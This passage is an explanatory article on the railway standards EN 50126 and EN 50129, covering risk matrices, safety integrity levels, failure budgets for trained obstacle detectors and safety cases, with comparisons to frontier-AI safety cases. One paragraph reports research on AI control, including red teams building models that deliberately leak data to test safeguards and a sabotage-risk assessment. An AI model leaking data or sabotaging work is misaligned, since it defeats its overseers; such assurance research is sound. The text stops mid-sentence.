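# The railway safety standard EN 50126 as a model for AI assurance

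## What EN 50126 requires, from concept to decommissioning

Railway companies use the European standard EN 50126 to specify how dependable and safe a system has to be, and then to show that the finished system meets the specification. The European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) publishes it in two parts. *EN 50126-1:2017* sets out the general process, and *EN 50126-2:2017* adds the methods for safety. They cover signalling, rolling stock and fixed installations, from a complete railway down to a single component, including software.

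Railways had a commercial reason to want common rules. Without them, a supplier whose equipment one national railway has approved may have to prove its safety again to the next. Cross-acceptance is meant to avoid this repetition, and BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British edition of the companion standard for signalling electronics, gives it as the purpose of a common European basis. Cross-acceptance is meant for generic products and for generic applications that suit a whole class of railways, not for a single installation on a particular line.

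EN 50126 sets out a procedure. CENELEC left targets for specific railway applications, rules for certifying products and approval processes out of both parts. The targets come chiefly from the law and from the railway duty holder, meaning the infrastructure manager or train operator responsible for the railway. A company that claims compliance with EN 50126 therefore claims to have met a target by following the standard's procedure, but compliance does not show that the target was strict enough.

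### Four properties and a conflict between them

RAMS stands for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time. Availability is an item's readiness to do its job at a given moment or over a given period, assuming it has the external resources it needs. Maintainability is the ability to stay in working order, or return to it, under given conditions of use and maintenance. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. The current definitions of availability and maintainability come from the November 2024 amendment to Part 1, CENELEC's *Railway applications*.

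These properties can conflict. A driver who stops at every doubtful signal is safe, but the stops delay that train and those behind it, so availability falls. Designers make the same trade-off in equipment. CENELEC's *prEN 50126-1* (2015), a draft of the current edition, defines a fail-safe product as one that enters or remains in a safe state when it fails. On a railway that state is usually standstill, which causes delays.

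Suppose that 50 driverless metro trains each run 20 hours a day, with obstacle detectors that each raise one false alarm per 100 operating hours. The fleet makes ten needless emergency stops a day. If the supplier makes the detectors less sensitive and false alarms fall to one per 10,000 hours, the fleet makes about 36 such stops a year, but the detectors may miss more people. The 2024 amendment covers both needless stops and missed people under one concept of risk, which CENELEC defines as the combination of how frequent a loss is and how severe it is. For safety the loss is harm, and for the other three properties it is lost operational capability, passenger discomfort or extra maintenance.

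### Defining the system and its hazards

The life cycle has twelve phases. IEC (2025), the international version derived from the 2017 European text, keeps them broadly unchanged. The same imaginary detector can illustrate each phase.

In phase 1, concept, the duty holder works out what the detector is for and what surroundings it will work in. The system boundary is set in phase 2, system definition and operational context. It might include the sensors, the processor and the output to the brakes, but not the brakes. CENELEC's definition of a technical system always excludes human operators, although the supplier has to design the interfaces with their behaviour in mind.

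Every later claim holds only within the system definition set in this phase. For example, a train at 80 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop, plus 22 metres for each second before the brakes take effect. An obstacle detector with a range of 300 metres is adequate at that speed. At 100 km/h, the train needs more than 400 metres, including a one-second brake delay, so the same detector can't give enough warning even when it is working correctly. The definition therefore has to state the speeds, weather, lighting and kinds of obstacle for which anyone may rely on the detector.

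In phase 3, risk analysis and evaluation, the analysts treat the detector as a black box and look for hazards only at its boundary, regardless of how the supplier will build it. CENELEC's example is unintended train motion, which can lead to a collision on the open line or a passenger's fall at a platform. For the detector, the obvious hazard is failing to report a person within braking distance. CENELEC does not expect the analysts to list every trivial hazard or find hazards beyond current knowledge. That limit is sensible for a brake or a relay, because engineers know well how these fail, but it is a larger concession for a new kind of sensor.

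From here on the project keeps a hazard log, which records each hazard, the decisions about it, the solutions adopted and their progress. An entry for the detector might read: "Person not reported within braking distance; risk too high; fence the line and test detection at 300 metres; fence complete, test outstanding." According to the 2015 CENELEC draft, the log also gathers the evidence that the safety requirements for every identified hazard have been carried out, and companies can share extracts from it with one another.

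### Deciding which risks are acceptable

A risk matrix is a common way to sort hazards by frequency and severity. Each cell shows how acceptable the risk is for that combination. The example below uses invented boundaries.

| Frequency of the loss, whole fleet | Minor injury | One death | Several deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: more than ten times a year | Undesirable | Intolerable | Intolerable |
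| Occasional: one to ten times a year | Tolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable |
| Rare: between once a year and once in 100 years | Negligible | Undesirable | Intolerable |
| Improbable: less than once in 100 years | Negligible | Tolerable | Undesirable |

When the detector raises a false alarm, the train brakes sharply, and about twice a year a standing passenger falls and is bruised. This harm is occasional and minor, so the risk is classed as tolerable. The analysts also estimate that once in ten years a train will kill a person the detector missed. This harm is rare but involves one death, so the risk is classed as undesirable, and the duty holder has to look for a way to reduce it. If fencing cuts the number of people on the track by a factor of twenty, the estimate drops to once in 200 years and the risk becomes tolerable.

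The weak point of the matrix is its calibration. An event that occurs once in ten years across 50 trains occurs once in 500 years per train. An analyst who read the rows of the same matrix as frequencies per train would have called the missed detection tolerable from the start, even without a fence. CENELEC covers calibration in an informative annex to Part 1, which gives guidance but imposes no requirements. The IEC version of that annex has example frequency scales by time and by distance, and several alternative sets of severity and acceptance categories. The user chooses among them.

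The duty holder also has to justify the acceptability rating in each cell of the risk matrix. CENELEC allows it to do this by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. An informative annex to Part 2 describes three methods for setting a risk acceptance criterion.

ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British approach. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefit, and a risk below a lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the two limits, the duty holder must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. An operator who declined to build the fence would have to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate in this way.

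GAME, from the French *globalement au moins équivalent*, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, so better performance on one hazard can offset worse performance on another. For example, a driverless line might be slightly worse than drivers at noticing a person lying on the track, but still pass because it never runs through a red signal.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in the population. The customary figure is 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, for children between 5 and 15. A new technical system may usually add no more than a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. This cap limits the risk to each individual, so a line with 200,000 regular passengers could meet it with an average of two deaths a year, which the matrix above classes as intolerable. The criteria can therefore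 give conflicting results for the same railway, and EN 50126 does not specify which one applies.

### From requirements to acceptance

In phase 4, specification of system requirements, the results of the risk analysis become requirements that a supplier can build to. Some are numerical, such as a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate at which a hazard may occur, usually given per operating hour. Others are qualitative, such as the use of trained staff. CENELEC pictures the whole process as an hourglass with phase 4 at its neck. The duty holder is mainly responsible for risk assessment in phases 1 to 3, above the neck, and the supplier for hazard control in phases 5 to 9, below it.

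Phase 5, architecture and apportionment, divides the requirements among the parts of the system. The detector's share of the target might be split among a camera, a laser scanner and the computer that combines their signals. For electronic functions, the supplier also derives a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of strictness. CENELEC does not permit SILs for non-electronic functions. Apportionment relies on the parts failing independently, but a single cause can disable several at once. Dense fog, for example, can blind both the camera and the scanner, in which case the second sensor adds far less protection than calculated. The supplier must analyse such common-cause failures as part of hazard control.

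Design and implementation (phase 6), manufacture (phase 7) and integration (phase 8) follow. Discoveries in these phases can send the project back to earlier work. For example, the designers might discover that low sun dazzles the camera, and that trains must run more slowly at dawn on one stretch. Under Part 2, this new operating rule requires the project to revise the risk assessment. The speed limit may then become a safety-related application condition, which the operator must meet for the system to be safe in use.

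Validation, phase 9, tests whether the completed system meets its requirements in its intended use. For the detector, this could mean runs on the real line, with dummies of different sizes on the track, in the weather conditions listed in the system definition. Validation depends on that definition, so if the supplier left out snow, there is no requirement to validate the detector in snow.

In phase 10, system acceptance, the organisation that will use the system or build it into a larger one decides whether to accept it. For acceptance, CENELEC requires that the project has developed, verified and validated the system in accordance with EN 50126, and that the system meets its specified safety requirements. The evidence includes the system definition, the requirements, a safety case arguing from evidence that the system meets them and, if required, an independent safety assessor's report.

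The assessor is a person or body that judges from the evidence whether the system meets its requirements. The assessor works before acceptance, reports on what they examined, and may attach further conditions to the system's operation. EN 50126 contains rules for how independent the assessor must be, but a system gets an outside assessment only where someone requires it, which limits the protection. Under cross-acceptance, a second railway can rely on an existing independent assessment of the detector as a generic product. It cannot rely on that assessment for the installation on its own line, where curves, platforms and fences differ.

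### In service and after

Phase 11 is operation, maintenance and performance monitoring, and for most systems it is by far the longest. CENELEC requires the parties to check and update the assumptions of the risk assessment throughout the life cycle. For the detector, the operator would count false alarms and missed objects, compare them with the estimates used in the matrix, and watch for changes outside the device, such as a new school beside the line, which can raise the number of people on the track. If the supplier modifies the detector, the standard applies to the modification but not to the unchanged parts. This rule suits equipment in which engineers can tell which parts have changed.

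Phase 12, the last, is decommissioning. Removing the detector removes a safeguard, so the operator has to decide beforehand what will protect people on the track instead, perhaps a driver or a lower speed.

### Editions in force and companion standards

The first edition of EN 50126 dates from 1999. CENELEC later planned a much larger successor. Its draft, *prEN 50126-1* (2012), would have absorbed the separate standards for signalling electronics and software as further parts. The committee stopped that work in March 2014 because it could not deliver a text for voting within its three-year limit. The edition of October 2017 has only two parts.

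Two companion standards remain separate from EN 50126. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, including the evidence needed for their acceptance, and EN 50716:2023 adds the requirements for software. Together, the three standards are the railway equivalent of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and a company that complies with them does not also have to demonstrate compliance with IEC 61508.

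The 2017 editions of both parts remain current, with amendments made in 2024. The November amendment to Part 1 mostly revises definitions and references, and national bodies have until 30 November 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards. Both parts are harmonised under Directive 2016/797 on the interoperability of the EU rail system. The Official Journal first listed CENELEC's *EN 50126-1:2017* in November 2023, and the latest entry for both parts dates from 13 April 2026. A product that conforms to a listed standard is presumed to meet the corresponding essential requirements of the directive.

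CENELEC approved a new edition of EN 50129 on 20 April 2026 and published it in May. The old edition may remain in national use until 31 May 2029. The Estonian standards body's catalogue lists the 2018 edition, EVS (2018), as withdrawn since 2 June 2026 but still conferring the presumption of conformity until the Official Journal changes its list. The catalogue lists no directive for the replacement, EVS (2026).

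## Dividing a tolerable hazard rate, and whether a trained model can carry its share

In phase 5, the supplier divides each tolerable hazard rate (THR) among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard. Each function's share is its tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), the highest rate at which it may fail unsafely. For an electronic function, the TFFR determines the safety integrity level (SIL).

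| SIL | TFFR per hour | Average time between unsafe failures of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. A function with a TFFR of 10⁻⁵ or more gets no SIL, only "Basic Integrity", the least demanding set of requirements.

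Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), by engineers from Hitachi, Siemens, Alstom and several national railways, applies these steps to three onboard modules of a driverless train. It starts from the limits in EU law: 10⁻⁹ per hour for a failure that can directly kill many people, and 10⁻⁷ for one that affects very few people but can kill at least one. It relaxes a function's limit wherever a technical system, member of staff or physical condition independent of the modules could also keep its failure from causing an accident. For example, a train that stops without its holding brake rolls away only if the track slopes. The resulting limits are 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) for the function that requests the holding brake, 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) for the horn and 10⁻⁹ (SIL 4) for the start of door opening.

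A higher SIL makes development slower and more expensive, so these results can force a design change. The designers had assumed that the module driving the train would need only Basic Integrity. The safety analysts could not confirm this, and suggested adding independent barriers or having a safety-related module supervise the driving commands. Some of the barriers they identified are still only proposals. The analysis also left out perception, the module most likely to contain a trained model.

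### Two functions and one target

In an invented example, a hazard has a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the failure of either of two functions is enough to cause it. The functions' failure rates therefore add, and an equal split gives each a TFFR of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3.

The calculation changes if the hazard occurs only when both functions have failed at the same time. Suppose function 1 fails λ₁ times per hour, and it takes T₁ hours to detect the failure and bring the train to a safe state. During that time function 2 fails with a probability of about λ₂T₁. Adding the opposite order of events gives the hazard rate:

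λ₁ × λ₂T₁ + λ₂ × λ₁T₂ = λ₁λ₂(T₁ + T₂)

With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and T = 1 hour for both functions, the hazard rate is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, 500 times lower than the target, although neither function would qualify for SIL 1 on its own. Much of this benefit comes from quick detection. If failures went undetected for a year, the hazard rate would rise to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, almost 18 times the target.

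The formula also assumes that the functions fail independently. If 1% of each function's failures come from a cause that disables both, those failures alone produce the hazard at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour (1% of 10⁻⁵). That is 500 times the contribution of independent failures, and it uses up the whole THR. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that common-cause failures completely dominate independent ones in practical railway systems.

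A supplier can also divide a target unequally. *A Safety Allocation Methodology for a New Train Development* (Cozzarin, 2017) considers a speed display that reads too low and an overspeed protection that should catch the error. With a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the display may fail at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour if the protection fails in no more than one case in 500, and both are then SIL 2. The display may fail ten times as often (SIL 1) if the protection is a tenth as likely to fail (SIL 3). The display's figure is a rate per hour, while the protection's is a probability per use. CENELEC lists confusing the two among the common mistakes in quantification, and it is easy to do with trained models.

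### Why conventional software has no failure rate

This arithmetic covers only random failures, such as a component wearing out. A programming error is a systematic fault. It is present in every copy from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the triggering inputs occur. Engineers have no component statistics for calculating how often that will happen.

Conventional software therefore gets no share of the TFFR. Its developers break the system requirements down into software requirements and then into components, and verify each step against the one before. A higher SIL requires more rigorous methods. If the developers follow the methods for the required SIL, the safety calculation treats the remaining faults as negligible. This is also why Cozzarin objects to lowering a function's SIL by shortening its detection time. Faster detection reduces the random hazard rate but does nothing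 about systematic failures, which the SIL also has to control.

Trained models do not fit this scheme, because a neural network will still misclassify some images even if its code has no mistakes.

### Giving the model part of the failure budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes treating these errors as random failures. Braband worked at Siemens Mobility and Schäbe at the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. They determine the SIL in the usual way, because the hazard analysis treats the system as a black box, whether it contains a relay or a neural network. The supplier then allocates the model part of the budget for dangerous random failures and has to show that the model stays within that share.

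A model with fixed weights is normally as deterministic as any other program, and will misclassify the same image every time. Its errors can still be called random because chance determines which images it receives on the railway. Braband and Schäbe treat these errors separately because machine learning fits a statistical model to a sample, so some error remains even when the developers have done everything correctly. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, call such errors systematic but still estimate a probability for them. Whether the errors are called random or systematic, the supplier has to estimate their probability.

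Braband and Schäbe show how with a deliberately simple example. A system sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to one measured value. The values in each class follow a normal distribution, and the system calls everything above a threshold z "right". The probability that it wrongly sends a "left" object to the right is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where m and σ are the mean and spread of the "left" class and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system has to learn m and σ from a sample, so the calculation uses pessimistic confidence limits for both. Each limit has a probability γ of being wrong, and the total allowance for the model is α + 2γ.

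IEC 61508 permits a SIL 1 system to fail in at most one demand in ten, and a SIL 4 system in at most one in 10,000. Braband and Schäbe split the SIL 1 allowance equally between the hardware and the model. The model's half is then divided as 0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. These are probabilities per demand, so a railway engineer would need to know how often demands occur to compare them with an hourly TFFR.

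The example works because Braband and Schäbe assume they know the true form of the distribution, which is why they call the example academic. The assumption matters more as the target gets stricter. An equal split at SIL 4 would leave the model a permitted error of 0.00005. Suppose one object in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the training sample, and the model always gets it wrong. These objects alone would produce 20 times the permitted error, yet a random sample of 1,000 objects has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

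Braband and Schäbe therefore end with a research challenge. Someone is given a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and may choose any classification method and, within limits, the number of points. The underlying model is unknown, and the decision has a SIL. The challenge is to find the assumptions under which a safety argument would satisfy a recognised standard, and a way to check those assumptions in practice. Braband and Schäbe conclude that if there is no answer for two dimensions, at least some classes of AI algorithm cannot be used for safety. A camera image, by comparison, has millions of dimensions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) is more pessimistic about the whole approach, arguing that fixed rules linking a SIL to a set of measures can hardly work for machine learning and that each system needs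 its own argument.

### Counting hours without a failure

A supplier that relies on experience in service instead of analysing the model needs at least 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours for SIL 4, according to Braband and Schäbe. The figure follows from assuming a constant failure rate λ, which makes the probability of seeing no failure in T hours e^(−λT). This drops to 5% when λT is about 3, so T hours without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/T. With T = 3 × 10⁸, the bound is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4.

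The imaginary fleet of 50 metro trains, each running 20 hours a day, accumulates 365,000 hours a year, so it would need about 820 years to reach the required total. A fleet of 1,000 trains would still need 41 years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. Braband and Schäbe add that the hours count only if all copies of the system are similar and work in similar environments. Retraining the model would put that similarity in doubt, and few suppliers would leave a model unchanged for 41 years. Braband and Schäbe conclude that operating experience cannot replace an analysis of the model, and these figures strongly support that conclusion for the strict SILs.

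### Converting accuracy into an hourly rate

In September 2026, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom compared the accuracy of AI models directly with the SIL bands. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, they write that models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy and that this falls short of the tolerable hazard rates. They say railways do not currently use AI in cases such as an obstacle on the rails because of the stakes.

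The conclusion may well be right for a model working alone, but it rests on comparing accuracy, which is a proportion of cases, with a hazard rate, which is a number of events per hour. To convert one to the other, an analyst needs to know how often the dangerous case arises. If a train meets an obstacle once per 1,000 operating hours and the detector misses 1% of obstacles, the hazard rate is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 100 times too high for a THR of 10⁻⁷. If a fence reduces obstacles to one per 100,000 hours, the hazard rate with the same detector falls to 10⁻⁷ per hour.

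Subtracting a program's accuracy from 100% gives its overall error rate, not its miss rate. If one image in 1,000 contains an obstacle, a program that always answers "no obstacle" is 99.9% accurate but misses every obstacle.

Camera images also arrive in sequences. The detector in the earlier example has a range of 300 metres, and at 80 km/h the train must start to react about 272 metres before the obstacle. At ten images per second, the camera takes about a dozen images in the 28 metres between. If the errors were independent, a detector that misses an obstacle in 1% of images would miss it in all twelve with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, which is implausibly low. But someone in dark clothing in front of a dark embankment looks much the same in every image, and if the errors are perfectly correlated, the probability remains 1%. The analyst has to measure how correlated the detector's errors are,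 and should count encounters with obstacles rather than images.

Counting encounters also makes testing more practical. With one obstacle per 1,000 hours, a THR of 10⁻⁷ allows the detector to miss one obstacle in 10,000. By the same 95% rule, a supplier could demonstrate this with 30,000 independent encounters and no misses. It could stage many of these with dummies or take them from recordings, instead of waiting 30 million operating hours. However, the test obstacles would have to resemble the real ones, whose distribution is unknown.

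Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to check whether a list of image classes is complete. They divide images into classes that the network treats as equivalent, and draw random obstacle images until every known class has appeared. They then calculate how many more draws would reveal, with a given confidence, an undetected class of a given frequency. If those draws reveal no new class, they accept the list as complete at that confidence level. The method still requires a large collection of images that includes every real kind of obstacle.

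Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend work on robustness, explainability and a precise definition of the conditions in which the model may operate. None of these gives a failure rate. A robustness certificate, for example, guarantees that changes smaller than a certain size to an image will not alter the model's answer, but the original answer may be wrong.

Railways have a per-task measure for people, the human error probability. A duty holder could in principle use it to check whether a detector misses fewer obstacles than a driver does. But public records of drivers' errors are scarce, according to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025).

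### A simpler system beside the model

Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid an extensive assessment of the model. Either its errors have no critical consequences, or a sufficiently simple conventional system with the necessary SIL checks every dangerous decision and can block it. In the second case, safety depends entirely on the conventional system.

This works well for speed, because a conventional computer only has to compare the train's speed with a limit. Europe's Rail treats automatic train protection as complete control of the overspeed hazard, provided that its input data are correct. A conventional computer has no comparably simple rule for deciding whether a shape on the track is a person, which is why the railway needs the trained model.

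A simple method can be much less accurate than a trained model. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of detecting that a train has run over something. A neural network reached a mean accuracy of 99.6%, while two conventional methods based on thresholds reached 85% and 88.6%, so the better of those two made more than 28 times as many errors as the network.

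Gleirscher and colleagues pair a neural network with a conventional image processor in their design for driverless freight trains. Both examine the track, and either can report an obstacle. They assume that each misses 4% of obstacles, so both miss the same one with a probability of 0.0016. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded images a day, one pair has a hazard rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Three pairs, any of which can stop the train, reduce the rate to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below their THR of 10⁻⁷.

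The result assumes that failures are independent. If 1% of one pair's misses had a cause that made the other two miss as well, the rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the THR. Gleirscher and colleagues test for independence by checking statistically whether the two channels rely on the same pixels. This is relevant evidence, but two channels can rely on different parts of a dark figure and both miss it. They also point out that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, so the signalling standards alone would not be enough to certify the design. In a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) consider freight and metro trains certifiable with the help of newer standards. They exclude high-speed passenger trains because they found no reliable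 failure figures for camera-based detection above 120 km/h.

The six channels also reduce availability, because a false alarm from any one of them stops the train. If each channel raised one false alarm per 100 operating hours and no two alarms coincided, the fleet of 50 metro trains would make 60 needless stops a day, compared with ten for a single detector.

A checker can make a system less safe. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) simulated a train in a shunting yard, with a real neural network detecting the signals. One safeguard was a conventional image checker that rejected any detection it could not confirm. The other was a "safety shield" with a map of the signals, which stopped the train if the network detected no signal where there should be one. The study ran 500 simulations of each combination.

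| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Checker only | 63.2% |
| Shield only | 82.8% |
| Checker and shield | 63.0% |

The perfect score without safeguards is worthless, because the network kept detecting stop signals that were not there and the train hardly moved. The checker removed every false detection but also many correct ones. In some runs, the network correctly read a signal as clear, the signal then changed to stop, and the checker rejected the new reading. The shield did not intervene because the train had already detected a signal at that place, so the train ran past the stop signal. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from the check and kept the shield, the share of safe runs rose to 80.4%. These percentages come from a simplified simulation and are a poor guide to real accident rates, but any checker that can overrule a warning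 adds a new way for the system to fail.

### Machine learning in EN 50716

EN 50716, the railway software standard, lists artificial intelligence and machine learning in its table of techniques for software architecture. For Basic Integrity the entry is a dash, which means no recommendation for or against. CENELEC considers it too early to relax the provisions, because no mature, widely accepted standards exist for verifying and validating machine learning in safety-critical uses.

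In April 2026 the committee circulated a draft amendment with more guidance. If a model performs a function with a SIL, developers have to write the model's program and the training algorithm according to the standard, like any other software. For the trained result they need additional methods, because no one can trace its behaviour back through a chain of requirements. CENELEC names four challenges that it calls hard, meaning that no one can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or with those under development:

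- The training data must be complete and accurate enough to make an unrepresented situation sufficiently unlikely in service.
- Testers cannot see or analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests have covered.
- Developers use machine learning because it generalises to cases that no one has specified, which makes it difficult to validate that the model has learned the correct function.
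- Models are open to adversarial attacks, and they lack an understanding of causes.

Braband and Schäbe's example depends on assuming the first of these. A failure budget limits how large the model's error can be, but a supplier cannot prove that the model meets that limit without showing that the data are representative.

CENELEC limited the amendment to clarifications and informative guidance, so it would not change what a supplier must do to comply. Much of the new text covers AI as a tool for developers, for example to draft code or test cases. The enquiry closed on 26 June 2026, and the draft is listed as unpublished, with publication planned for April 2027.

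## The EN 50129 safety case and its counterparts for AI

A railway supplier has to present more than evidence about software. Under EN 50129, the supplier of a signalling system writes a safety case, a documented demonstration that the product meets its specified safety requirements. Researchers who study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, use the same term for a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given context.

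### What the safety case contains

An EN 50129 safety case has six parts:

1. The system definition identifies the product, its boundary and its interfaces. For the imaginary obstacle detector, this would include the exact version of the model's weights.
2. The quality management report describes how the supplier controlled design, purchasing, manufacture and changes, so that every unit matches the one it tested.
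3. The safety management report covers the hazard log, the risk assessment, and verification and validation.
4. The technical safety report explains why the design is safe. It has to show that the product works correctly, stays safe when a component fails and withstands outside influences such as heat.
5. The part on related safety cases lists those on which this one depends, such as the case for the brakes.
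6. The conclusion argues from this evidence that the product is safe, provided that its users meet the stated conditions.

Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR) uses a similar structure for whole projects. Its 2021 *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* requires applicants to include the heading of any section they consider irrelevant and explain why it is irrelevant. Applicants may cite the safety plan only for what the project has achieved, not for what it intends to do. They must also keep the documents for the product's service life plus five years, partly so that investigators can use them after an accident. For a trained model, it would make sense to keep the training data and every released set of weights too.

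The 2026 edition of EN 50129 adds a section on a safety report for Basic Integrity functions, according to BSI's published contents list.

### Reusing a case on another railway

A supplier that sells the detector to ten railways can avoid writing ten complete safety cases by writing a generic product safety case for the detector and, if useful, a generic application safety case for a class of uses such as driverless metros. Each line then needs a specific application safety case that refers to the generic ones. CRR authorises a project only on the basis of a specific case. In its guidance on safety plans, CRR suggests writing generic cases for products likely to be reused, to minimise repeated assessment.

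The author of a generic case does not know the line on which the detector will run, so the case includes safety-related application conditions. The author of the specific case has to show that the project fulfils each condition, or carry it forward as a condition of the new case. For a metro line, the result might look like this:

| Condition in the detector's generic case | Treatment in the metro line's case |
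|---|---|
| Trains run at no more than 80 km/h | Fulfilled: the train protection system enforces the limit |
| Trains brake at 1 metre per second squared or more | Fulfilled: the brake supplier's safety case guarantees it |
| Staff clean the camera lens every day | Carried forward to the operator's maintenance rules |
| No driverless trains run in snow | Carried forward to the control room's rules |

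The operator must therefore fulfil any conditions that the equipment cannot. On the fenced line described earlier, a detector that misses 1% of obstacles just meets its tolerable hazard rate. If staff stop cleaning the lens and the detector misses 5%, the hazard rate rises to five times the tolerable rate, although the safety case has not changed.

Two safety cases can also be correct separately but fail to show that the combined system is safe. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) shows how to join the cases for the onboard and trackside parts of the European Train Control System, and warns that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. Suppose the brake supplier guarantees a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared on dry rails but only 0.8 on wet ones. At 80 km/h, with a one-second delay, the train needs about 331 metres to stop on wet rails,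 but the obstacle detector's range is 300 metres. Each case is accurate, but the train can still hit someone in the rain. Whoever joins the cases has to notice that one depends on the other.

### Meeting requirements or achieving an outcome

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose that developers write a safety case before major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Their examples come from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. A case needs an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The reader should assume the system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise.

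Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must show that the risk is acceptable. A developer cannot complete it by showing only that the design follows safety standards or that the tests used the best available techniques. The developer must also do more than show that it followed its own safety framework, its policy for assessing and reducing risks. It has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

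The contrast with railways is smaller in practice because EN 50126 derives the requirements from a risk assessment, so a product that meets them should also achieve an acceptable outcome. In the draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the independent assessor also judges whether the product is fit for its purpose in relation to safety. But a compliant product can still be unsafe if the analysts overlooked a hazard or set a requirement too low.

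An illustrative objective from Buhl and colleagues makes the difference clear. The risk is unacceptable if a system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose a developer specifies that its model must refuse 99.9% of requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, and tests confirm that it does. The model meets its specified requirement, but if users make a million such requests a year, it answers 1,000 of them. To stay below 10⁻⁷, each answer must have, on average, less than a one in ten billion chance of leading to such an event, which refusal tests cannot establish.

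An argument about the outcome addresses the right question but is much harder to verify. By the 95% rule used earlier for operating hours, a developer would need 30 million years without such an event to demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁷ per year, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch an "inability argument" that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. They present it only as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient. Experts first decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and the developer then tests for them, commissions outside attacks on the model and forecasts how much its capabilities could grow with better tools. These methods can make a catastrophe seem unlikely, but they do not produce a probability anywhere near as precise as 10⁻⁷, whereas an EN 50129 assessor has a definite requirement to check.

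Researchers have since worked out parts of such cases in more detail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks the claim that a model cannot cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks into smaller claims and links these to test tasks. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company will not leak sensitive data. The evidence would come from a red team that builds models to leak data deliberately and tests whether the company's safeguards stop them. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which was already in use, and judged the risk of sabotage by the model to be very low but not completely negligible, a verdict that cannot be compared directly with a numerical objective.

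### A safety case for a driverless regional train

The German project safe.trAIn, which ended in March 2025, developed a railway safety argument for a trained model. It studied a driverless regional train that uses machine learning to detect obstacles on the track. Participants included Siemens, the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, the standards body DIN and several TÜVs, Germany's technical inspection bodies.

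*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the argument, which starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", known weaknesses of AI that can make a system less safe. The team adapts each concern to the train, divides it into concrete goals and sets a checkable requirement, usually a test threshold. For example, "lack of robustness" could lead to the goal of detecting people in fog, and then to a maximum share of people missed at 300 metres in a given visibility. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, the project drew the safety case in goal structuring notation, a diagram that connects claims to their supporting evidence.

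Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods sufficient for 17 of the 22 concerns. Some of the evidence comes from tests, such as performance tests for overfitting and trials on the train's own computer for hardware problems. Other concerns, such as poor design choices, require reviews and documentation. They dismissed the concern that the meaning of an obstacle might change over time, because humans will not evolve during the life of a train. That is true of people, but other things on the track can change in that time. Shared electric scooters, for instance, became common only after 2017.

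The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

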